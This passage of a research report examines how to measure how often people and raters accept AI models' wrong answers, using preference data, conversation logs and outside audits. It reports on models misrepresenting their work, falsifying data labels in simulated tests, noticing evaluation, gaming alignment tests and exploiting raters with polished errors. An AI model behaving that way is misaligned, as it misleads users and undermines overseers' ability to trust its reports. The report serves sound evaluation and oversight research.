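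The coding-deception test for GPT-6 Astra likewise uses tasks that OpenAI selected to elicit dishonesty. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a second test, where a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behavior, and it doesn't expect the coding-deception rates to match those in real use.

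Small changes to such tests can also change the ratios greatly. OpenAI slightly updated the search-tool test after Astra's release. An appendix added at the end of September gives failure rates of 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of about 49, compared with 10 before the update.

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for more deliberate deception. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo doesn't consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about its alignment, because Apollo had only three days for testing and the model often mentioned that it was being evaluated. At the highest reasoning setting, it did so in 50.6% of samples, according to OpenAI's card.

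### Sincere errors

Like the deployment simulations, OpenAI's monitor does not count honest mistakes, and it can flag false claims that nobody believes. The deception rate can therefore fall without much change in how often users accept wrong answers. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 replies, 600 contain an error that the user accepts. A monitor flags 210 replies, including 60 of the 600. Even if the developer eliminated everything the monitor flagged, users would still accept 540 wrong answers.

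OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy do count sincere errors. For GPT-5, OpenAI had a language model with web access check answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI found that GPT-5 Thinking gave 78% fewer replies with a major factual error than o3. In the same kind of test, GPT-5.2 Thinking was about as accurate as its predecessors or slightly better. With web browsing, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five fields, including law and tax.

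The factuality tests in the GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra cards instead use the user-reported conversations described earlier, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than those in ordinary use. Every conversation in the tests also contains something a user recognized as wrong, so errors convincing enough to escape notice are likely to be underrepresented, which is a further drawback for studying misleading answers.

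The earlier factuality test came closer to measuring false approvals than its published results suggest. To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had picked out of the answers, and the people and the grader agreed on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did, which means that people had approved false claims that the grader caught.

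With a few more numbers from that exercise, outsiders could estimate a false approval rate for individual claims. Suppose people and the grader judged the same 1,000 claims and both called 100 of them false. They disagreed on another 250, and inspection showed that these included 120 false claims that only the grader had caught and 30 that only the people had caught. The known false claims would then total 250 (100 + 120 + 30), and the people would have approved 120 of them, or 48%.

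The real rate would be higher if the people and the grader had both accepted some of the same false claims. It would probably be higher still for users, who read a whole answer without being told which claims to check. OpenAI must have had most of these counts when it validated the grader, but the card includes only the 75% figure.

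## Giving outside researchers preference data and conversation logs

If OpenAI had published a few more counts from its grader check, outsiders could have estimated how often people approve false claims. With the underlying records, they could do such calculations without waiting for a developer to publish the right numbers. They would need preference data, which show raters' choices, and conversation logs, which show what users asked and what the model answered. Public collections of both exist, but they mostly cover volunteers and older models rather than the raters who help train current models.

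### What a useful preference record contains

| Field | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Prompt and any earlier conversation | Experts can't judge an answer without the question |
| Every answer the rater saw | The rejected answer may have been the right one |
| The rater's choice | Training rewards the answer the rater chose |
| Time spent | Hurried raters may miss errors that patient ones catch |
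| Rater's expertise | Some errors fool everyone, others only non-specialists |
| Instructions | A rater told to pick the more engaging answer may pick a false one correctly |
| Reward-model score of each answer | The reward model may disagree with the rater |
| Version of the model that wrote each answer | Raters' choices can then be followed through training |

Preference data and conversation logs need to identify the exact model version. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model while visitors to Chatbot Arena were voting on a different, experimental version. Findeis (2026) compared the two on the same prompts in a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*. The experimental version gave the longer answer in at least 97% of pairs. It was also more enthusiastic and used more bold text. Votes for it are therefore a poor guide to what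 people would think of the model they could download. The comparison was possible only because Arena's team had published the experimental version's answers.

### From choices to errors

Experts would first grade both answers in a random sample of pairs, without seeing which one the rater chose. The most informative pairs have one right answer and one wrong one, because the rater could have avoided the error.

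These pairs may be scarce. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and half of the errors occur in pairs where both answers are wrong, only a tenth of pairs have exactly one right answer. Finding 200 of them would take 2,000 pairs and 4,000 expert grades, or about $138,000 in expert pay at the rates used earlier. Pairs with two wrong answers are also useful, because they can show whether the more polished error usually wins, which would mean that training rewards polish.

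A regression can then separate the effect of correctness from the effect of style. Let p be the probability that a rater chooses the first answer. Then

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = cC + lL + kK + fF.

C is 1 if only the first answer is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. L, K and F measure how much longer, more confident and more heavily formatted the first answer is. The regression estimates c, l, k and f, the weights of these qualities in raters' choices.

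In this invented example, answers differ only in correctness and length. An auditor has 1,000 pairs of answers from an early round of training and 1,000 from a late one, and each pair has one right answer and one wrong one.

| | Early round | Late round |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the wrong answer was longer | 500 | 800 |
| Of those, rater chose the wrong answer | 300 (60%) | 480 (60%) |
| Pairs in which the right answer was longer | 500 | 200 |
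| Of those, rater chose the wrong answer | 100 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| All wrong choices | 400 (40%) | 520 (52%) |

L is 1 when the right answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. Raters chose the right answer 80% of the time when it was longer, so c + l = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. They chose it 40% of the time when it was shorter, so c − l = ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41. Solving these gives c = 0.49 for correctness and l = 0.90 for length, so length had almost twice the influence of correctness. If the two answers had been equally long, raters would have picked the right one only about 62% of the time.

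Neither weight changed between the two rounds, so the raters haven't become worse. They made more wrong choices because the model's wrong answers had become longer, and these raters favor longer answers. Rater exploitation would produce this pattern, but so would a switch to harder tasks on which wrong answers tend to be longer. The auditor could distinguish between these explanations by having both versions of the model answer the same prompts.

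The weight on length also isn't purely a measure of bias, since a longer answer may be more complete. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) assumes that length is an undesirable influence and uses a regression to remove it from an automated comparison of models. A small experiment would be more convincing. Editors could lengthen some answers without adding information, and raters could judge both versions.

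### Testing the reward model

An auditor can use reward-model scores to find where a mistake entered training. If the rater chose the right answer but the reward model scored the wrong one higher, the reward model failed to learn from the rater. If the rater chose the wrong answer and the reward model also scored it higher, the reward model probably learned the rater's blind spot.

The auditor can also test the reward model directly by polishing wrong answers with headings, confident wording and extra detail, while leaving the mistakes in place. If polishing raises an answer's score by 2 points, then by the formula given at the start, the reward model predicts that 88% of raters would prefer the polished version. The auditor should polish right answers in the same way, because a reward model that gives every answer a higher score for headings is less worrying than one that scores a polished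 error above a plain correct answer.

Automated graders, which often do a similar job, have shown this weakness. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that language models acting as judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made the automated evaluations much better on factual accuracy, but it did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations, possibly because the crowdworkers hadn't noticed the errors.

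### What public votes have shown

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a free toolkit that looks for the traits voters favor. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of answers and decides which has more of a given trait, such as confidence. The toolkit then compares its decisions with people's votes and calculates what the team calls strength, which works out to

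strength = (pairs won by the answer with more of the trait − pairs it lost) / all pairs.

The team applied it to 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected between June and August 2024.

| The answer... | Strength |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is longer | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| is more confident | 0.10 |
| admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |

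So the better-formatted answer's win rate was 17 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Strength depends on how often two answers differ as well as on how much voters care about the difference, so these figures don't show that voters care more about formatting than about accuracy. If accuracy differed in only 20% of pairs, a strength of 0.11 would mean that the more accurate answer won 78% of those pairs. If accuracy differed in 60% of pairs, the same strength would mean that the more accurate answer won only 59% of them.

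Gemini's rating of which answer is more accurate isn't a reference grade either. If Gemini and the voter both missed the same polished error, the toolkit would count the vote as one for accuracy. Findeis and colleagues also note that their results are correlations, so confident answers may win because voters like confidence, or because models tend to sound confident when they are right.

The preferred style varies by task. Findeis found that voters slightly favored concise answers for professional emails (0.10) but favored longer ones for songwriting (0.20). A regression that gave length the same weight in every task would not capture this difference.

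The MultiPref dataset is useful for studying expertise because two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers. Experts still preferred longer answers, but less strongly than the other judges did. The strength of this preference was 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of experts, 0.37 for both sets of non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Audits should therefore ask experts whether each answer is right, because asking which one is better would let style influence their judgments.

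Chatbot Arena's staff have tried to remove the influence of style from its rankings. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group behind the site, reported that rankings changed after controlling for length and formatting. The method, which Arena describes in a later version of the post, is a regression much like the one above. It includes a score for each model's overall strength, along with differences in answer length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Arena later added controls for sentiment, but it cautions that positive answers may also tend to be better, which an observational analysis can't rule out.

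Style control doesn't measure correctness. Any voter preference that the style terms don't explain still counts toward a model's score, even if the model won the vote with an invented statistic or a false citation. A model that misleads voters this way would keep its high ranking. An audit would also need the experts' verdict on each answer.

Experts could also use Arena's data for this. Arena (2025) published 140,000 conversations with votes from April to July 2025. Each record includes both full answers, the models' names and the vote. The key fields Arena lists do not include the voter's expertise, the time spent or a reward-model score. But they are enough to re-grade Arena votes as proposed earlier, if the auditor accepts models from mid-2025.

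An auditor should check two features of this release before using it. First, about 30% of the votes come after the first in a session. By then the voter has learned which models wrote the earlier answers, and the winning answer has become part of the conversation that the next two models continue. Gemini models did worse in these later votes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, so the results depend on which votes are included. Second, the share of prompts labeled as "instruction following" fell largely because Arena had switched to a stricter labeling model. Someone tracking prompts over time could have mistaken the drop for a change in what people asked.

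The public collections differ from a frontier developer's private data in different ways:

| Public data | What it contains | Main difference from private data |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Votes on people's own prompts | Volunteers compare finished models from many companies |
| *VisionArena* | 30,000 conversations about images with votes | Also volunteers, and only image questions |
| MultiPref | Expert and non-expert verdicts on the same pairs | No series of training rounds from one commercial model |
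| PRISM | About 8,000 conversations, with details of each annotator | Controversial topics, on which few answers are simply wrong |
| WildChat | Conversations with ChatGPT from 2023–24 | No choices between answers, and old models |

None of them contains the instructions that a frontier model's raters followed or the scores its reward model gave.

### Replaying public conversations

WildChat is a collection of anonymized transcripts from people who gave permission to publish them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues used it to test how well outsiders could do deployment simulation without OpenAI's private logs. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, and compared the rates of misbehavior in those replies with the rates in real use.

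Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, which is clearly better than chance but still wrong more than a third of the time.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't see a model's full chain of thought. For the categories concerned with misaligned behavior, such as lying about tools, hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.115), but with only three models and some of the 20 categories to compare, the test could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy. The team expects the chain of thought to matter more for some categories than for others. Known falsehoods would presumably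 be the hardest to identify without it, since that category depends on what the model's reasoning indicated.

An auditor with no private access can therefore use public conversations to look for large differences, such as a tenfold gap between two models. The fall from 2.1% to 1.6% in OpenAI's published deception rates would be far too small to detect this way. The auditor can also test several companies' models on the same conversations, which is difficult with private logs. But the error of 2.44 may not apply to other companies' models, because WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations. Other developers could repeat OpenAI's comparison on their own models and publish the error without releasing any conversations.

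WildChat could also supply the prompts for a re-grading audit. Experts and ordinary raters would judge new replies from current models, at the cost already estimated for a chat audit. This would produce an actual false approval rate, but only for requests people made in 2023 and 2024. It would provide little evidence about long coding tasks or questions that depend on uploaded files. Newer models may also have been trained on some of the conversations.

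### Ways of giving access

| Route | What outsiders could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Re-grade and analyze the records as often as they like | Nobody can take the data back if it identifies someone |
| Donation by users | Read whole conversations and question the users | Donors are unrepresentative and have no rater records |
| Secure room | Read private records without taking copies | Experts have to work inside it |
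| Queries run by the developer | Get totals from the full dataset | Outsiders can't read the answers or easily check the totals |
| Staff embedded in the company | Use the reward model and unreleased versions | The company controls access |

Unlike the other routes, donated conversations let researchers ask donors whether they believed an answer at the time and whether they later found it to be wrong. This would help measure how often people discover a mistake after approving it, which replayed conversations can't do.

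A secure room is probably the best choice for preference data. At 24 minutes each, 2,000 expert grades take 800 hours, or four weeks' work for five experts. Preferably, an independent organization would run the room so that the developer can't see which records the auditors examine.

Queries run by the developer would suit the regression, once experts have graded a sample. The auditor writes the program, and the developer runs it on the full records and returns only the weights. Even aggregate results can reveal information about individuals. Suppose an auditor asks for the average error rate of 40 raters, and then for the average of the 39 who don't speak Finnish. The auditor can calculate the Finnish speaker's error rate from the two averages. Developers can prevent this by refusing queries about small groups or adding a little random noise to each result.

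Embedded staff could see the most, including how the reward model scores answers they write themselves. Their findings are useful to the public only if the staff are allowed to publish them, and there have already been disputes over publication.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Removing names from a conversation doesn't make it anonymous, because the remaining details can together identify someone. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) observes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that a user may reveal an occupation, a location, health concerns and political leanings in a single session. Removing all such details would make some answers impossible to grade, because a doctor can't tell whether a dose is right without knowing the patient's age and weight. That is another reason to prefer a secure room over a heavily edited public release.

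Consent also has limits. ChatGPT users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data might not expect an outside lawyer or doctor to read what they wrote. WildChat's users agreed to publication, but asking permission can skew a sample if people with embarrassing medical or legal questions refuse more often. And users cannot consent for a friend or patient whose problem they describe.

Raters need protection as well, because they could lose work over a record of their mistakes, and someone with an unusual specialty and language is easy to identify. An auditor needs to know which verdicts came from the same rater, but a random code for each rater is enough for that. The data can also list a broad specialty, such as "medicine" instead of "pediatric cardiology".

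The instructions and reward-model scores are probably the most sensitive fields for the developer. A rival with enough scored answers could train an imitation of the reward model. Raters' choices are also expensive to collect. When Arena released its first 33,000 conversations, it cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on its unpublished preference data for Llama 2. A developer could reduce the risk by releasing records from a retired model, or by disclosing only which answer in each pair scored higher. Either would still allow a useful test of whether raters and reward models favor polished errors.

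### Whether EU access rules reach chatbots

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission added ChatGPT to that group on August 31, 2026, by designating it a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's new duties apply from January 2027, so as of early December 2026 researchers can't yet use them to obtain its data.

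It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that combines chat with web search, but many conversations involve no search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they consider the question open. The Commission had not published its decision when Mast (2026), a media-law researcher, commented on it in early September in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*. Mast expects other chatbots with search functions to be designated too once they reach the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU.

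The access rules already cover some AI-written answers because those answers appear in a designated search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using the rules to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

The DSA offers two kinds of access. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can request data that is publicly accessible on the service, which for a chatbot is unlikely to include other people's conversations. Private data is available only to "vetted" researchers, which would exclude a commercial auditing firm. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that vetted researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge.

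The research must also concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to public health, consumer protection or elections. A study of how often people accept wrong medical answers would probably fit, while one about wrong answers to programming questions would be harder to justify.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples of data that researchers can request. They include users' interactions with a service and the results of A/B tests, the kind of test that produced OpenAI's deception figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The list doesn't mention raters' preference data, but it isn't exhaustive. A company can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, though commercial concerns may lead to stricter conditions, such as access only in a secure room. It can object that the data doesn't exist, so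 researchers couldn't find out how long OpenAI's raters spent on each answer if OpenAI never recorded it.

OpenAI files its DSA reports through an Irish company, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would presumably decide on requests. According to the regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants who want personal data must comply with data protection law, which may mean formally assessing the risks to the people concerned. The regulator then has 80 working days to send the company a request or explain why it won't, and it can extend that deadline. If a researcher applied at the start of January 2027, OpenAI might not receive the request until late April or May, and it could then ask for changes.

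Experience with other platforms suggests further delays. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot program, reports that significant practical barriers remained when the procedure was adopted. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access even to public data.

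## Why developers resist, and whether planned audits would produce the figure

A basic audit of chat answers would cost a large developer very little, so money is unlikely to be the main reason developers publish so few figures on how often people approve wrong answers. They have trade secrets and users to protect, and lawsuits to avoid. Even so, they have begun to give outside evaluators access, and six companies have promised to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Under their published terms, none of the planned audits would compare experts' verdicts on real answers with those of ordinary evaluators, but some would give auditors much of the access they need to do so.

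### Trade secrets

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after its first training on a large body of text, including training on approval. A rival could learn a lot from the records, because instructions to raters show what a company considers a good answer, and a collection of errors that raters approved shows where its product is weakest. Evaluators who have seen this material would still know it after changing jobs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because information about training is commercially sensitive.

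This concern led to a dispute over who controls publication. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals.

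Both companies disputed parts of this account (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said the account didn't describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. The sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but one source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

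OpenAI's reply describes looser terms than those it published a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. One excerpt lets assessors publish research only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing, and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including those of any "versions and snapshots" the public has never used. Another excerpt exempts noncommercial research on versions that OpenAI has released.

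Under the exemption, a university team running a re-grading audit could publish how often raters approved a released model's errors. Testing whether training caused those approvals would also require the "before" checkpoint. Because that checkpoint is an unreleased snapshot, the team would need OpenAI's permission to publish the comparison.

Trade secrets are a better reason to protect an audit's records than to hide its result. If an auditor reports that raters approved 120 of 200 wrong answers, rivals learn nothing about how the developer trained its model. METR's recent work at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can publish a headline figure while keeping the evidence private. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of an earlier period. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks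 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which relied on the same kind of privileged access. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

The drawback is that nobody else can check the work. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on AI research at the company. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the missing details could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) answered the same day, under the same title, that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the report but doesn't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence.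 He asked for a copy by December 11.

Byrne's distinction is useful for a re-grading audit. A second auditor or a regulator could re-grade a few hundred of the answers in confidence while the public saw only the totals.

Some of the protections under discussion would make the measurement harder. One idea, reported by Reuters, is to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would limit leaks, but a fair comparison of two companies needs the same experts to grade both sets of answers, so the auditor would have to visit the companies one after the other. Another idea is to have company employees watch the evaluators work, but the employees could then learn, before the audit was finished, which answers the experts had marked wrong.

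### Users' privacy

Experts would have to read users' conversations, and if an evaluator leaked any, users would reasonably blame the developer for sharing them. A developer's duty to its users and its own interests therefore both give it reason to refuse access.

Privacy is a good reason to refuse an auditor a copy of the logs, but a weaker reason to refuse an audit. The auditor needs only about 2,000 conversations, can read them in a secure room or ask users for permission, and would publish only counts. Privacy is also a weaker objection to sharing preference data when raters invented the prompts.

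### Legal liability

A developer that measures how often people accept its model's wrong answers creates a record of what it knew. Suppose an internal audit found that 2% of a chatbot's medical answers were both wrong and accepted. Lawyers for someone harmed by such an answer would ask what the company did after learning this. A company that had never measured the rate could say it hadn't known. Developers therefore have a reason not to measure it, and if they don't, a later auditor will find no records to examine.

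Developers that publish a figure also risk action by regulators who think it is wrong. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals software for summarizing patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general's office announced a settlement after concluding that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose accurately how reliable its products are.

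A rate that low is hard to demonstrate. If a product's true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of finding none in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 100,000, that chance falls below 5% only once n reaches about 300,000, so a tester must check that many outputs and find no severe errors. At 24 minutes per output and $86 an hour, the figures used earlier for chat answers, the experts' pay would come to about $10 million.

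The Texas case is therefore mainly a warning against publishing figures that a company can't support. A developer would be much safer reporting a false approval rate of 60%, give or take 7 points, along with its sample size and definitions. Its sales staff might still object, because that rate would look terrible beside a competitor's exaggerated claims.

Developers can't keep regulators away by staying silent either. In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about sycophantic and delusional chatbot outputs and warned that some of these outputs might break state law. They asked the companies to allow independent audits and to let the auditors publish without prior approval. Such audits would come close to the measurement discussed here, since flattery works by winning approval. But an auditor could satisfy the request by counting sycophantic replies,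 as OpenAI's monitor counts deceptive ones, without checking whether anyone believed them.

### Publishing first

The most open developer could easily end up looking the worst. If one developer reported that raters approved 55% of its wrong answers and its rivals reported nothing, headlines would name only that developer, and readers couldn't tell whether the rivals' rates were 40% or 80%. Even if a rival did publish a figure, the two might not be comparable, because one company might have given its raters ten minutes and the other three minutes.

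Economists have a standard reply to this worry. Suppose three developers have false approval rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, and customers assume that any developer that stays silent has the average rate, 50%. The first developer gains by publishing. The average for the two silent developers is then 60%, so the second gains by publishing too, and customers can work out that the third has a higher rate.

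The argument works only if customers believe that each company knows its own rate. A developer that has never measured its rate can stay silent without implying anything, and customers may not pay enough attention to infer anything from its silence anyway. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to stall before any developer measures its rate.

Refusing access doesn't always protect a company. Thomson Reuters at first denied a Stanford team studying legal research tools access to its Westlaw tool, but the team's first results still covered another Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. The company also had something to lose by cooperating, because the Westlaw tool, once tested, hallucinated more often than either of the other two commercial tools.

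### When the figure becomes a target

Once a company's reputation depends on a number, its staff will work to improve the number, which may not improve the product. AI safety benchmarks already have this problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report.

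The false approval rate would be easy to game. The imaginary model from the start got 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and raters approved 60 of those. If it made another 100 errors, so obvious that raters approved only 5 of them, its false approval rate would fall from 60% to 32.5%. Users would be worse off, with twice as many wrong answers and 65 approved errors instead of 60. No developer would choose this, but training that rewarded a low rate might push a model towards it. A more likely way to lower the rate is to attach a warning to every answer, so that raters reject more answers, both wrong and right.

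Both tricks become visible if the auditor also publishes the number of approved errors per 1,000 outputs and the approval rate for right answers. Drawing a new sample of real requests for each audit also helps, because a developer can't train its model on questions that users haven't asked yet.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, but in a re-grading audit the developer could use the time to train its model on the errors the experts had found, then dismiss the published rate as out of date. The auditor could prevent this by sharing only the totals before publication and the individual answers afterward, or by grading a new sample from the corrected model.

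### What developers would gain

The measurement would be valuable to some customers. A bank that uses AI to draft reports has to decide how carefully its staff should check them, and the error rate alone isn't enough to decide that. If a supplier could show that ordinary reviewers catch 80% of the errors in contract summaries but only 30% of those in financial models, the bank would know where to assign its specialists. Such results could help the supplier win business, even though the 30% figure is unflattering.

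Re-grading also improves training data. Each approval that an expert overturns gives the developer a corrected example, and the pattern of overturned approvals shows which tasks need better raters. OpenAI got some of this benefit when it had contractors re-examine answers marked flawless. Better data gives developers a reason to measure, but it doesn't give them a reason to publish, because they get the full benefit from a private audit.

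A rule that applied to every company would do more to encourage publication, because nobody would have to go first. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI backed a House bill that would require leading developers to accept outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body. Such a body could standardize the details that make rates comparable, such as how long raters get for each answer, but it could also choose standards that make its members look good.

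Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change companies' behavior by themselves. Bogen listed measurement standards, a duty to correct deficiencies and ways to tell outsiders about failed checks among the things that are missing.

### The evaluators already inside

Several nonprofit and commercial evaluators have recently begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, or are about to. Their projects are the best available guide to what developers will allow.

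| Evaluator | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks with a few models, their full chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months, with selected checkpoints and relevant training data |
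| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company laptops and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, comes closest to addressing misleading answers. Its work begins in early December 2026, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The team could examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, and perhaps estimate how much deception the company's monitor misses as models' reasoning becomes less informative. That would make OpenAI's published deception rates much easier to interpret.

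The planned audit would not produce a false approval rate, because the agreed material doesn't include raters' verdicts or users' conversations. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. One modest request would be for the counts behind OpenAI's test of its factuality grader, in which the grader caught false claims that people had approved. Transluce will publicly report what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

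METR's project at OpenAI includes access to checkpoints from a large training run, as did the earlier study of o3 by OpenAI and Apollo Research. With those checkpoints, expert grades and ordinary raters, researchers could run the paired comparison from the Wen experiment. METR plans to look for misaligned behavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, which would not measure whether people can spot the model's errors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this and the other OpenAI projects, including one by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

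Apollo Research will examine whether training gave models an incentive to undermine human control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Training incentives also cause rater exploitation, and some of the same records would be relevant to both questions. But a model can learn to write convincing wrong answers without trying to undermine human control, so the false approval rate would remain unknown even if Apollo found no such incentive.

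### Who chooses, who pays and who can publish

These projects give evaluators less access than OpenAI first promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

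OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce staff member. Transluce accepts no payment for the project, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that payment never depends on the results, but an evaluator who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient.

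The terms of publication vary:

- Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company.
- Apollo can publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can report what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence.
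- At Anthropic, METR can publish without the company's consent. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes these terms on a Ukrainian news site.

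A false approval rate for a released model should pass all these restrictions, since the rate alone reveals neither customer data nor the model's design. Transluce's terms would block the comparison with an unreleased checkpoint, and OpenAI's older contract could too. Legal privilege is a possible loophole for any developer, which could have its lawyers commission the measurement and then argue that the result is a confidential communication with them.

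*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) quotes critics who worry more about friendships between auditors and company staff than about contracts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that embedded auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find them hard to criticize. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A re-grading audit is less exposed to this risk than most audits because its experts can mark answers without meeting anyone at the company. However, the people who choose the sample and write the grading instructions may still know staff there.

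Krywko also reports a disagreement about the method. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, isn't convinced by sampling random interactions for people to evaluate, because "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen." That is a fair objection to relying on random samples for early warning, but a random sample is the right way to measure how often a known problem occurs. Still, Steinhardt's view suggests that Transluce may not make such an audit its first priority.

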